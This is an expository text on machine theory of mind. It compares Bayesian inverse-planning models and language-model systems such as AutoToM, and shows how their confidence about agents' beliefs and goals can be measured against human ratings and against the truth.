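A high correlation means more if simpler explanations do worse, so Baker and colleagues removed parts of the model and tested what was left. One reduced model, TrueBelief, assumes that the agent already knows what is in every spot. Another, NoCost, assumes that walking costs nothing. The third alternative, MotionHeuristic, predicts ratings from how far the agent moves toward one place or another, without representing a mind. It uses weights fitted to people's answers, with 10 weights in the first experiment and 48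 in the second.

| Model | Desires (Exp. 1) | Beliefs (Exp. 1) | Cart locations (Exp. 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief fails because a student who knew that L was behind the building would not walk there and back only to eat at K, so the model has to treat the detour as a mistake. NoCost fails because it assumes that walking takes no effort, so it cannot use the length of a detour as evidence that the student strongly wanted a particular truck or was quite sure of finding it.

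MotionHeuristic matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although it contains no beliefs. Baker and colleagues nevertheless call it "qualitatively poorly calibrated to human judgements", using "calibrated" to mean close to people's ratings rather than to the truth. Its predictions covered too narrow a range and mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside either. They roughly separated high ratings from low ones but did not show how high or low the ratings were, a fault that correlation does not penalise.

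The belief correlations alone are therefore no reason to prefer the full model. The evidence for it is the narrow range of the heuristic's predictions and the results in the other two columns of the table. The same full model handled desires, beliefs and cart locations, while the heuristic needed new weights for each task and still did much worse on two of them. However, the second experiment has few paths, and its estimates for the weaker models are imprecise. The heuristic's 95% interval in that experiment is 0.10 to 0.83, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the full model.

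### Where people became less sure

In several food-truck scenes, people were uncertain for the same reasons as the full model. When the student went straight to K, people inferred that K was the favourite but could infer little about the other two trucks or about what the student expected behind the building. When the student checked the far spot, found it empty and came back, people could not tell whether the student had been hoping for L or M, and the model's estimates for the two trucks also became indistinguishable.

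Unfinished paths had a similar effect. Some animations stopped just as the far spot came into view, after the student had paused for a moment. If L was parked there, people took the pause as weak evidence that the student had hoped for something else, but if the spot was empty, the pause didn't help them choose between L and M. The model's inferences followed the same pattern, and people's and the model's inferences were both more confident when the whole path was shown.

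In the 2011 article, Baker and colleagues left all 24 unfinished paths out of the analysis. Conversations with participants afterwards suggested that many had found these scenes confusing, and ratings of them varied more. The 2017 analysis included unfinished paths and treated the weaker inferences as a success for the model. If both analyses used the same ratings, some of the apparent caution may come from averaging the answers of people who were confused or disagreed.

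The cart experiment is a clearer test because the paths are ambiguous. In one example, the agent looks in the north spot, walks to the west spot and eats there. The west spot probably holds A, but it could hold B if A is in the north and closed. If the agent never errs and all 24 worlds are equally probable at the start, five of them fit this path. A is in the west in four of those five, so an ideal observer would be 80% sure of it. In people's judgments and the model's estimates, A was also probably in the west, but B remained possible.

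Watching an agent for longer doesn't always make its beliefs and goals easier to infer. On the longest path, the agent looks north, west and east, then returns to the west to eat. Three arrangements explain this. The west spot may hold B, with C in the north and a closed A in the east. Or it may hold C, with A and B both closed in the other two spots, in either order. Under the same assumptions, each arrangement has a probability of one third. Baker and colleagues found that both people and the model were less certain here than after the shorter path that ended in the north.

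The evidence on this point in the maze and food-truck articles consists of selected scenes in which the two sets of ratings look alike. Neither article gives a measure such as entropy for each scene, which would show how closely the model's uncertainty follows people's across the whole set. In a plot of all 114 cart judgments, the axis for people's mean ratings ends at 0.5, while the axis for the model extends to 0.8. This suggests that the model was more confident in its top-rated arrangement than people were, at least in some scenes.

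Part of that gap may come from the rating scale. The methods section does not explain how ratings from 0 to 10 became probabilities. If the researchers divided each person's six ratings by their sum, someone who gave one arrangement a 10 ("definitely") and the other five a 2 each would count as only 50% sure of it.

### What the researchers did not ask

The methods sections of the 2009 and 2017 articles do not describe asking participants how confident they were in their own answers. The closest measure of their confidence is from the maze experiments, where participants rated how likely the goals were relative to one another. In the first food-truck experiment, participants rated the student's degree of belief, so a rating near the middle of the scale could reflect either the student's uncertainty or the participant's.

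A separate confidence rating could have shown whether people who judged an alien's earlier goal in hindsight expected erratic behaviour or doubted their own judgment, and whether those who saw unfinished paths were cautious or confused.

The correlations from all five experiments measure agreement with human ratings. They provide no evidence of calibration to truth, because the researchers did not score anyone's answers against the truth. The student was a triangle following a path that the researchers had laid out, so it had no real beliefs to check answers against. The maze paths did have intended destinations, but the researchers had decided how many led to each goal. A count of correct answers would have depended on that choice and would not have shown how often such inferences are right about real people.

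## How a machine arrives at a confidence value

Current systems get their confidence values in four main ways. They calculate a posterior exactly from a hand-built model, assemble one from a language model's estimates, read off the probability that a language model gives to an answer word, or ask a language model for a rating. The same value means something different in each case. For example, two systems can observe the same student walking past the same food truck and both report a confidence of 0.9, although one calculated it with Bayes' rule and the other wrote "0.9" because it was a likely continuation of the text.

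### Exact posteriors

In the maze and food-truck studies, researchers build the models by hand. They list the possible goals and beliefs and choose the priors and β. A program then applies Bayes' rule to every combination of goal and belief.

Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, built such a model for people who steered a figure through small mazes. Each maze had four exits in different colours, and people sometimes did not know which exit had which colour. The model therefore covers four goals and 24 arrangements of the colours. It must also represent what the person knows about the walls. Walls could stand in about 1.85 × 10⁷⁸ ways in a grid of 13 by 20 squares, so Pöppel and Kopp assume that the person either knows the whole layout or treats every unseen square as open. That leaves 4 × 24 × 2 = 192 combinations, few enough for exact calculation.

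A probability of 0.9 from an exact posterior means that 90% of the agents who took this path would have the goal in question, if agents held the listed goals and beliefs as often as the priors assume and chose their actions as the model describes. The arithmetic adds no error, so if the number is wrong, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Anyone can inspect the assumptions and change them.

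### Posteriors assembled from a language model's estimates

Building a model by hand takes a lot of work, and the result handles only one kind of scene. A language model can supply parts that would otherwise be built by hand. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tried this in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, using a variant of the food-truck scene with three restaurants. The agent can see from the start that the Chinese restaurant is open. It walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food.

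OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, each with a starting probability of 5%. At every step, it estimated how likely the agent's possible moves were under each hypothesis, and a program used these estimates to update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. The hypothesis that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican ended up with 48.4%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the probabilities of the same 20 hypotheses, it gave this one 1.2%. In a second version of the scene, the agent turned back even though the Japanese restaurant was open, and the Bayes' rule calculation gave the hypothesis 0.3%.

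The 48.4% has the form of a posterior, but it is only as good as the likelihoods behind it, which are a language model's guesses about how people behave. Some of the hypotheses also overlap, such as that the agent chooses at random and that it isn't picky and will take whatever is convenient. Hypotheses that describe nearly the same tastes split the probability between them, so the figure for any one of them understates the machine's confidence in those tastes.

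Other planners of this kind get their estimates differently. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) trains a small language model on examples of what agents do with particular goals and beliefs, then uses it to steer a larger one without retraining it. The larger model's action probabilities go into Bayes' rule. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) builds a model of a rational agent from language for each new situation.

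### The probability of an answer word

Researchers can also ask a language model whether an agent likes apples and read off the probabilities it gives to "likes" and "dislikes" as the next word.

In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a scene in which a man stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told the model what was in the containers, what the man believed was in them and which one he went to, then asked what he liked. They took the model's probabilities for the permitted answer words and rescaled them to add up to one.

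Rescaling can make a weak preference look strong. If a model gave "likes" a probability of 0.3 and "dislikes" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.6 over words that were not permitted, rescaling would raise them to 0.75 and 0.25. GPT-4o also splits "dislikes" into two pieces, and Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates the probability of such words.

A more basic problem is that the number isn't a direct measure of confidence about the man's desires. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) interpret it as the model's confidence about which word should come next. That would be a good guide to the man's desires if GPT-4o worked them out from a stable understanding of how desires and beliefs lead to actions. To test whether it does, the researchers also had GPT-4o predict the man's action for all 243 combinations of beliefs,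 desires and contents. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate from these predictions what it should conclude about his mind after seeing an action.

In the 2025 analysis, the conclusions GPT-4o gave directly did not correlate positively with the calculated ones. The researchers then changed the scene to a film festival, where a screening that starts in 90 minutes replaces the distant basket. The correlation there was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs. The tests used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so current models may be more consistent. Still, they show that one language model can yield two quite different confidence values for the same belief, one when researchers ask about the belief and another when they calculate it from the actions the model predicts.

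### Ratings that a language model states

The simplest method is to ask the language model how sure it is. The answer, such as "90%", is generated text and need not match any calculation or count of past successes. It may still be informative if training has taught the model to give higher numbers when it is more likely to be right.

A language model's stated confidence depends on details of the prompt that should not affect it. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three language models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. Their stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. Overconfidence fell when the researchers asked for the confidence first and then for the answer in a separate prompt.

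*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence ratings of 54 openly available language models with those of people who answered the same two-choice questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time for people and 57% of the time for the models, where chance is 50%. The probabilities of the models' answer words distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's ratings did. A language model may therefore produce useful information about its own reliability that its stated rating leaves out. The task did not involve inferring anyone's mental state, so the result may not apply to confidence in inferred beliefs and goals.

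People's own confidence ratings may not be posterior probabilities either. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) proposes that a person interpreting someone else's mind settles on one interpretation and attaches a single confidence value to it, instead of keeping a probability for every alternative. If so, a machine's stated rating resembles a human rating in form, though not necessarily in quality.

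Researchers can also ask a language model the same question many times and use the share of each answer as its probability. For one-word answers sampled at the model's unaltered probabilities, this share approaches the probability the model assigns to the word. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the share averages over different lines of reasoning. With ten samples, the standard error is 16 percentage points when the true share is one half. More samples reduce this random error but do not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

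### AutoToM step by step

AutoToM, an inverse planner by Zhang and colleagues, automates both the inference and the choice of what to model. GPT-4o carries out the steps in response to separate prompts.

AutoToM first identifies whose mind the question is about. It then lists that agent's actions and words in order, with the state of the world at each moment. Next it chooses an initial model containing the elements the question needs, which may include the state and the agent's observation, belief, action or goal. At first, it considers only the last moment in the story.

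For each unknown in the model, GPT-4o proposes a small number of hypotheses. AutoToM discards hypotheses if one of its own estimates gives them a low probability. For example, if a character is in another room, it discards the hypothesis that she sees what happens in the shop. This step mainly saves computation. Without it, AutoToM processed 53% more text per question, and its average accuracy on five sets of test questions was 81.2% instead of 82.4%.

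The system then estimates a series of small conditional probabilities and multiplies them. For a belief, the calculation is

P(b | s, a) ∝ Σ P(a | b, g) × P(b | b₀, o) × P(o | s) × P(b₀) × P(g)

Here b is the agent's present belief, b₀ its earlier belief, o what it observes, g its goal, a its action and s the state of the world. Summing over every remaining hypothesis about the earlier belief, the observation and the goal leaves a probability for each possible present belief.

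For these estimates, Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4o a description of, say, an agent's goal, belief and action, and ask it to answer A if the action is likely and B if it is unlikely. They don't explain how they turn the letter into a number, either in their account of the method or in the prompts they print. The natural way would be to use the probability GPT-4o assigns to the letter A.

If AutoToM does this, the number is the probability that GPT-4o calls the action likely, which can be very different from the probability that the agent would take it. One of the prompts includes the instruction "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely." Suppose an agent would take an action 90% of the time with one belief and 20% of the time with another. With equal priors, the first belief should have a posterior of 0.82. But the action is possible with either belief, so GPT-4o might give answer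 A ("likely") a probability of 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second, and the posterior would be 0.51. The posterior can also be too high. If the true probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 but GPT-4o gave A 0.95 and 0.05, the posterior would be 0.95 instead of 0.60.

AutoToM has no explicit rationality parameter β, so the sharpness of these judgments serves the same function. When Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM's confidence with human ratings from the classic experiments, they included in the prompts the assumption that agents are roughly rational.

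After each inference, AutoToM scores the model it used:

score = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

The entropy here uses natural logarithms, so an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.693 nats instead of 1 bit. AutoToM accepts the answer once the score exceeds −0.693. Otherwise, it tries adding mental variables to the model and keeps the one that raises the score most.

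In one example, a monkey damages the roses of Kavya, a florist, without her knowledge. The initial model includes what she might have observed and believed but not what she did. AutoToM then adds her action, arranging the bouquet, and her goal of making a beautiful one. Adding the action brings no penalty because it is visible in the story and is not a mental variable.

| | Initial model | Revised model |
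|---|---|---|
| Mental variables | Observation, belief | Observation, belief, goal |
| Probability that she believes the roses are fresh | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Entropy of the answer | 0.693 | 0.135 |
| Charge for mental variables | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Score | −0.733 | −0.195 |

To move the answer from 0.50 to 0.97, the new information has to be about 32 times as likely if the roses are fresh as if they are damaged. That ratio seems reasonable, because few florists would knowingly put damaged roses into an anniversary bouquet.

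The threshold is much easier to pass than this example suggests. With two possible answers and three mental variables, a score above −0.693 only requires one answer to reach a probability of about 0.67. The penalty for extra variables is also small. A variable that raises an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers entropy by slightly more than the 0.02 penalty for adding it.

If the score is still too low and no further variable helps, AutoToM adds the previous moment in the story and starts again. Often it doesn't need to. In one example, Mark has opened and closed a stove and four kitchen cabinets and is about to open the microwave. The question is whether he thinks there is salmon in the microwave, assuming he wants salmon. The story has 23 moments, but AutoToM uses only the last one, because that is enough to give "yes" a probability of 0.998. On the question set this example comes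 from, a version that always used every moment processed more than five times as much text and was right 76% of the time, compared with AutoToM's 83%.

### Does selecting for low entropy reward confidence?

AutoToM scores models higher when they give a decisive answer, but that answer can be wrong. Suppose a story contains no clue about what an agent believes, so the right probability is 0.5. Because a language model's estimates always vary somewhat, three candidate models might give the belief probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.80. If the models have the same number of variables, AutoToM selects the third. A system that regularly did this would report 0.80 for beliefs that agents hold only half the time.

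The variables AutoToM adds do bring in real evidence. Kavya's bouquet is part of the story, and the first model left it out. AutoToM can add only variables from a short list used in established models of decision-making. Choosing variables this way also improved accuracy. Across the five sets of questions, AutoToM was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% when it could not add variables and 72.6% when it always used the same full model of observation, belief and goal. GPT-4o on its own reached 63.4%.

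These figures show that adjusting the model helps, but they don't show that entropy is a good guide to adjusting it. Real evidence should sometimes make an observer less sure. In the earlier example, the observer's confidence that Harold thought the library was open fell from 0.64 to 0.50 when the observer saw him carrying a book due tomorrow. A rule that keeps an addition only when entropy falls would leave the book out, and the confidence would stay at 0.64.

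New variables also help only if the language model fills them in correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe a case much like Kavya's in which AutoToM went wrong. Kofi, a chef, puts peanut butter into a groundnut soup. An apprentice replaces it with tomato paste, and Kofi goes on cooking, with no sign that he noticed. AutoToM nevertheless treated him as having seen the tomato paste, and gave a very high probability that he believed it was in the soup. Its explanation cited his action and his goal, the same kinds of evidence that gave the right answer about Kavya. It corrected its answer only after a user pointed out that Kofi might not have seen the swap and that he wanted peanut butter in the soup.

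A fairly simple test could settle the matter, using the existing questions, whose correct answers are known. Researchers would record AutoToM's probability before and after each adjustment. If the added variables bring in real evidence, answers whose probability rises from about 0.5 to about 0.97 should be right about 97% of the time. Researchers would also need a comparison system that uses the same language model and the same list of variables but chooses among them at random, or by how well the enlarged model predicts the agent's actions. If choosing by entropy raised confidence more than these alternatives did without raising accuracy, the objection would hold. Zhang and colleagues' published comparisons don't settle this, because every version that adds variables uses the same score to choose them.

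### Switching models when behaviour is surprising

Pöppel and Kopp's system also starts with a simple model and looks for a better one when that model fails, but it responds to surprise instead of uncertainty. They call this approach satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and memory settle for an option that is good enough.

Pöppel and Kopp asked 122 people to steer through six mazes, two under each of three conditions, and collected 687 complete paths. In the first condition, people saw the whole maze and a single exit. In the second, they saw the maze and all four exits but had to find out which one had the right colour. In the third, they saw a single exit but only the parts of the maze near their figure. For each condition, Pöppel and Kopp built a specialised model that assumes the agent knows only what people in that condition knew.

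The switching system begins with the simplest model, which assumes that the agent knows everything and only its goal is uncertain. Each action adds to a running total of surprise, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the action. An action with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. When the total passes 20, the system checks how well each of the three models explains everything the agent has done so far, and adopts the best. It then raises the threshold by half to avoid repeated checks.

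The average surprise per path was 34.2 for the switching system, 43.7 for the full model with its 192 combinations, and between 45.6 and 49.0 for the specialised models on their own. Switching was also about 13 times as fast as the full model. The full model did worse than switching partly because it had so many possible explanations that it could seldom make a firm prediction.

Entropy would have been a poor way to choose among these models. Pöppel and Kopp averaged the entropy over everything each model had to infer, which put the full model at a disadvantage simply because it had more uncertain quantities to infer. A model that assumes the agent knows where everything is has no uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, even if that assumption is wrong. AutoToM's score is less affected because it counts only the entropy of the answer. But a false assumption about what an agent can see may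 still make that answer look certain, as it did with Kofi.

Surprise never goes down, so long paths trigger a review even when the model is right. Every step also looks surprising in open spaces, where many steps are equally good. Pöppel and Kopp therefore also tried a measure that compares each action with the most probable one and adds nothing if the agent takes that action.

The switching system can also be too confident early on. Someone who does not know which exit is right tends to try the nearest first, and the simplest model would infer that this exit is the goal. In one path that Pöppel and Kopp show, the system did not switch models until step 34. They scored the system on how well it predicted people's next steps, assuming that good predictions require a reasonable idea of what the person wants and believes. That assumption is plausible, but the scores do not measure how often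 the inferred goals were right at a given level of confidence, even though each person's goal was known.

### When the true explanation is missing

As the example of the student on the bench showed, leaving out the true explanation inflates the probabilities of the others. If m is the probability, after the observed actions, that the truth is something else, then

reported probability = actual probability / (1 − m)

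With m at 0.4, for example, a hypothesis that deserves 0.58 gets 0.97.

Watching an agent for longer can make this worse. Suppose the agent's real goal is not on the list, and each of its steps has a probability of 0.6 under that goal, 0.2 under listed goal A and 0.1 under listed goal B. Each step doubles the odds of A against B. If A and B start out equal, A has a probability of 0.97 after five steps. If the real goal had been on the list with the same prior as A and B, A's probability would be 0.004 after the same five steps.

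Mark's search for salmon is a realistic case. AutoToM compares two hypotheses: he thinks the salmon is in the microwave, or he thinks it isn't. It leaves out a third, that he doesn't know where the salmon is and is trying one place after another, which is probably true of a man who has just looked in a stove and four cabinets. Opening the microwave fits the first hypothesis far better than the second, so AutoToM assigns the first a confidence of 0.998. The same reasoning, applied at each earlier step, could have led AutoToM to assign near-certain confidence that Mark expected to find salmon in the stove, and then in each cabinet in turn.

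Discarding unlikely hypotheses can discard the true one. To follow an agent's goals as it acts, AutoToM keeps up to 20 hypotheses and drops any whose probability falls below 10%. If one goal has a probability of 46% and six others have 9% each, only the first survives, although the agent is more likely to have one of the other six. The system then refills the list with new proposals, which may include a dropped goal.

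A catch-all hypothesis offers some protection. GPT-4o's list of hypotheses for Gelpí and colleagues included one in which the agent chooses at random. When the agent turned away from the open Japanese restaurant, the planner assigned a combined 41.8% to this hypothesis and two others that involve no firm preference. In the example with goals A and B, if the agent has four possible moves at each step, adding random choice with the same prior as A and B would reduce A's probability after five steps from 0.97 to 0.24, which is still far too high but no longer close to certainty.

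The total surprise could also serve as a warning, because it measures how badly even the best model on the list predicts the agent's behaviour. Pöppel and Kopp would like a system to recognise when none of its models fits and to start adapting them or building new ones. Their system does not do this yet; it always picks the best model it has and becomes more tolerant of surprise each time.

A machine could also report a range instead of a single number, such as 0.24 to 0.97 for goal A, because the value depends on whether the list includes random choice. Researchers in other areas of machine learning already represent uncertainty about probabilities similarly, for example with sets of probability distributions. According to Cuzzolin, nobody has yet used such methods to model other minds.

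## How to compare a machine's confidence with people's

A machine is calibrated to truth if, among all the inferences to which it gives a probability p, a share p turn out right, whatever the value of p. In symbols:

P(right | confidence = p) = p

A machine's confidence agrees with human confidence if the machine gives each goal or belief in each scene the same probability that human observers do. Agreement differs from calibration, which compares the machine's confidence with facts about the agents.

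A machine can match people's confidence without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose people watch 100 agents and are 90% sure each time that the agent wants A, but only 70 of the agents do. A machine that also assigns a probability of 90% each time matches people perfectly but is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Now suppose that 50 agents walk straight toward A and 50 wander. In the first group, 45 agents want A, and people are 0.9 confident that each one does. In the second, 30 want A, and people are 0.6 confident. A machine that assigns 0.75 to all 100 agents is also calibrated, because 75 of them want A. Yet its confidence differs from people's by 0.15 in every scene and is the same whether an agent walks directly or wanders.

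Researchers don't always distinguish between how often a machine is right and how often people pick its answer. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, quote several published explanations of calibration that fit both readings. For example, if an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, the event could be that the machine is right or that a person picks that answer. The difference also matters in practice. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several measures of language models' uncertainty that correlate strongly with people's uncertainty, but still calls for better calibrated measures.

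### Checking confidence against the truth

A reliability curve plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of inferences that are right on the vertical axis. A calibrated machine's points lie on the diagonal. If a machine makes 100 inferences, each with a confidence of 0.8, and 65 are right, its point is 0.15 below the diagonal, which means it is overconfident. A point above the diagonal would mean it was underconfident.

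Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the curve into one number. Researchers sort the inferences into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |share right in bin k − mean confidence in bin k|

Here nₖ is the number of inferences in bin k and N is the total. For the 100 inferences above, the ECE is 0.15.

The ECE depends on how the inferences are binned. Suppose the machine also makes 100 inferences at 0.4, of which 55 are right. It is underconfident by 0.15 there, so with two bins the ECE is still 0.15. With a single wide bin, the mean confidence and the share right are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using the most bins for which the share right still rises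 from each bin to the next.

ECE usually covers only the hypothesis the machine finds most probable, so it doesn't matter how the machine divides the rest among the other goals. It also gives a perfect score to a machine that reports its overall success rate every time. The Brier score is harder to satisfy. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the inference is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the 100 inferences at 0.8:

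Brier score = (65 × (1 − 0.8)² + 35 × (0 − 0.8)²) / 100 = 0.25

Lower scores are better. The machine would also have scored 0.25 by saying 0.5 every time, and would have scored 0.2275 by saying 0.65 every time. Overconfidence therefore added 0.0225 to its score, which is the square of the 0.15 gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

A machine that can tell easy cases from hard ones does better still. Suppose it gives 0.9 to 50 of the inferences, of which 45 are right, and 0.4 to the other 50, of which 20 are right. Its ECE is zero, like that of the machine that always says 0.65, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.165. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones, so it is best to report it with a reliability curve.

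### Two machines that correlate perfectly with people

Measures of agreement need only human ratings, so researchers can use them even when nobody knows what the agent wanted. Different measures can score the same machine very differently. Suppose people watch an agent partway through a maze and assign probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to goals A, B and C. Two machines are shown the same scene.

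| | People | Timid machine | Bold machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.68, 0.29, 0.03 |
| Pearson correlation with people | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope of the fitted line | | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Mean absolute difference | | 0.107 | 0.053 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.05 |
| Acts if a goal is above 0.5? | Yes | No | Yes |
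| Acts if a goal is above 0.65? | No | No | Yes |

Compared with people's probabilities, the timid machine's are 60% closer to an even split and the bold machine's are 30% further from it. An assistant that helps the agent once a goal's probability exceeds 0.5 would act on people's probabilities and the bold machine's, but not on the timid machine's. With a threshold of 0.65, it would act only on the bold machine's.

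Pearson correlation does not detect this because it measures how well the points fit a straight line, whatever the line's slope and intercept. Baker and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that computing it amounts to fitting a slope and an intercept to the data. The motion heuristic in the food-truck study could therefore correlate well with people's belief ratings even though its predictions covered too narrow a range.

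Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two raters or two instruments. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones relative to the other, as a timid machine does. The rank correlation between the two raters is still 0.94. The article recommends plotting the difference between the two ratings against their average, which makes the pattern visible. *Measuring core temperature using the proprietary application and thermo-smartphone adapter* uses the concordance correlation coefficient, which is below 1 unless the two values in every pair are equal. In the maze example, this coefficient is 0.69 for the timid machine and 0.97 for the bold one.

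The slope is the simplest measure that distinguishes the two machines. With people's probabilities on the horizontal axis and the machine's on the vertical axis, a slope below 1 suggests that the machine is underconfident, and a slope above 1 that it is overconfident. Some researchers plot people's probabilities on the vertical axis instead, which reverses the meaning and would make the slopes here 2.5 and 0.77.

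Mean absolute difference is easy to understand, since it is in units of probability, but it doesn't show the direction of the error. A divergence compares the two sets of probabilities as wholes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, use to compare language models' judgments of emotion with people's, is

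JSD(h, m) = ½ Σ hᵢ log₂(hᵢ / qᵢ) + ½ Σ mᵢ log₂(mᵢ / qᵢ), with qᵢ = (hᵢ + mᵢ) / 2

where hᵢ is people's probability for goal i and mᵢ is the machine's. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no goal in common. Like mean absolute difference, it doesn't show whether the machine is too timid or too bold.

### Being unsure in the same scenes

People find some scenes harder than others, and a machine should ideally be less sure in those scenes too. None of the measures above tests for this alone. If the divergence were zero in every scene, the machine would be less sure in the same scenes as people, but a larger divergence may come either from a different level of confidence or from the machine favouring a different goal.

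Pearson correlation can be high even when the machine is most confident in the scenes where people are least confident. Suppose there are 20 scenes with two possible goals each, and people and the machine favour the same goal in every scene. In ten scenes, people give that goal a probability of 0.9 and the machine gives it 0.7. In the other ten, people give it 0.7 and the machine gives it 0.9. The correlation over all 40 probabilities is still 0.80.

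Researchers can reveal the fault by calculating the entropy of people's probabilities and of the machine's in each scene, then correlating the two lists. In this example the correlation is −1. This is the measure that directly tests whether the machine is unsure where people are unsure. It would be a useful check on AutoToM, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to choose among its models partly by how low their entropy is.

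A high correlation of entropies doesn't mean that the machine is as unsure as people are. If the timid machine treated every scene as it did the maze, its entropy would rise and fall with people's but always be higher. The average gap in entropy measures this difference. In the maze example, the timid machine's entropy is 0.25 bits above people's and the bold machine's is 0.25 bits below. Without its sign, the gap would make the two machines look equally good. Entropy also doesn't depend on which goal is rated most likely. A machine that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 would have the same entropy as people while favouring the wrong goal.

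Researchers must also decide whether to use the entropy of the group or of its individual members. If half the observers are sure of A and half are sure of B, the entropy of their averaged probabilities is 1 bit, but the average of their individual entropies is zero. The first measures disagreement within the group, and the second measures its members' own doubt. Moore and colleagues, who worked mostly with multiple-choice questions, measured the group's uncertainty by the spread of its answers and each person's by how long they took to answer.

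### The ceiling set by disagreement among people

Even a machine that predicted human opinion perfectly would not correlate perfectly with a set of ratings, because a different group of people would have given slightly different ones. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation a machine can be expected to reach. A perfect predictor would give, for each scene, the mean rating of an unlimited number of similar people. The measured mean is this true mean plus noise, and the variance of the noise is the variance of individual ratings divided by the number of raters. So

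ceiling = √(variance of true means / (variance of true means + average variance of noise))

Suppose the true mean ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 across scenes, and individual ratings of the same scene have a standard deviation of 0.3. The ceiling on the correlation between the machine's confidence and the average human rating is then 0.80 with 4 raters per scene, 0.94 with 16 and 0.99 with 100. A correlation of 0.78 would be close to the ceiling with 4 raters but well below it with 100.

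The ceiling is higher than the correlation between two groups of people, because both groups' ratings contain noise. Cumlin shows that two similar groups should correlate at about the square of the ceiling, which is 0.88 for groups of 16. For almost 5,000 speech clips with eight ratings each, the formula predicted a correlation of 0.80 between two halves of the raters, using ratings from only one half. The actual correlation was also 0.80.

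A single person does much worse than an ideal predictor. In the example with 16 raters, one person's ratings correlate at only about 0.52 with the mean of the other 15. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore distinguishes a typical individual's performance from an ideal predictor's. A machine with a correlation of 0.6 could beat the typical person and still be far below the ideal predictor.

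With few raters, the ceiling can be quite low. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images, with a median of five ratings per image. The mean ratings from two random halves of the data correlated at 0.356. Means from half the ratings are noisier than means from all of them, so the study applies the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r), which gives a reliability of 0.525. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, about 0.72. The machine's correlation with people was 0.262, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its poor result.

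If the machine's answers vary from run to run, the highest correlation to expect is lower still. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates this limit as the square root of the product of human and machine reliability. With a reliability of 0.88 for people and 0.80 for the machine, the limit is 0.84.

Noise affects the other measures too. With 16 raters and the same standard deviations, even a perfect machine would have a mean absolute difference of about 0.06 from the measured ratings. This is more than the bold machine's 0.053, so a single scene could not show that the bold machine was too bold. Many scenes could, but only if researchers put the machine's confidence on the horizontal axis when they fit the slope, so that a perfect machine's expected slope is 1. If they put people's ratings there instead, noise in the ratings flattens the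 line, and a perfect machine would have a slope of 0.88 and look timid.

### Counting scenes instead of ratings

Baker and colleagues had people rate three possible beliefs in each of 73 scenarios, which gives 219 points on a plot. These points are not independent, because once the three probabilities in a scenario add up to one, any two determine the third. The timid machine gave A 0.16 too little, so it gave B and C a total of 0.16 too much, and one error appears at three points. The three ratings also share a path, and anything odd about how the scenario looks can affect all of them.

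A perfect correlation within one scene is weak evidence, because three pairs of unrelated numbers drawn from a bell curve correlate above 0.9 about one time in seven.

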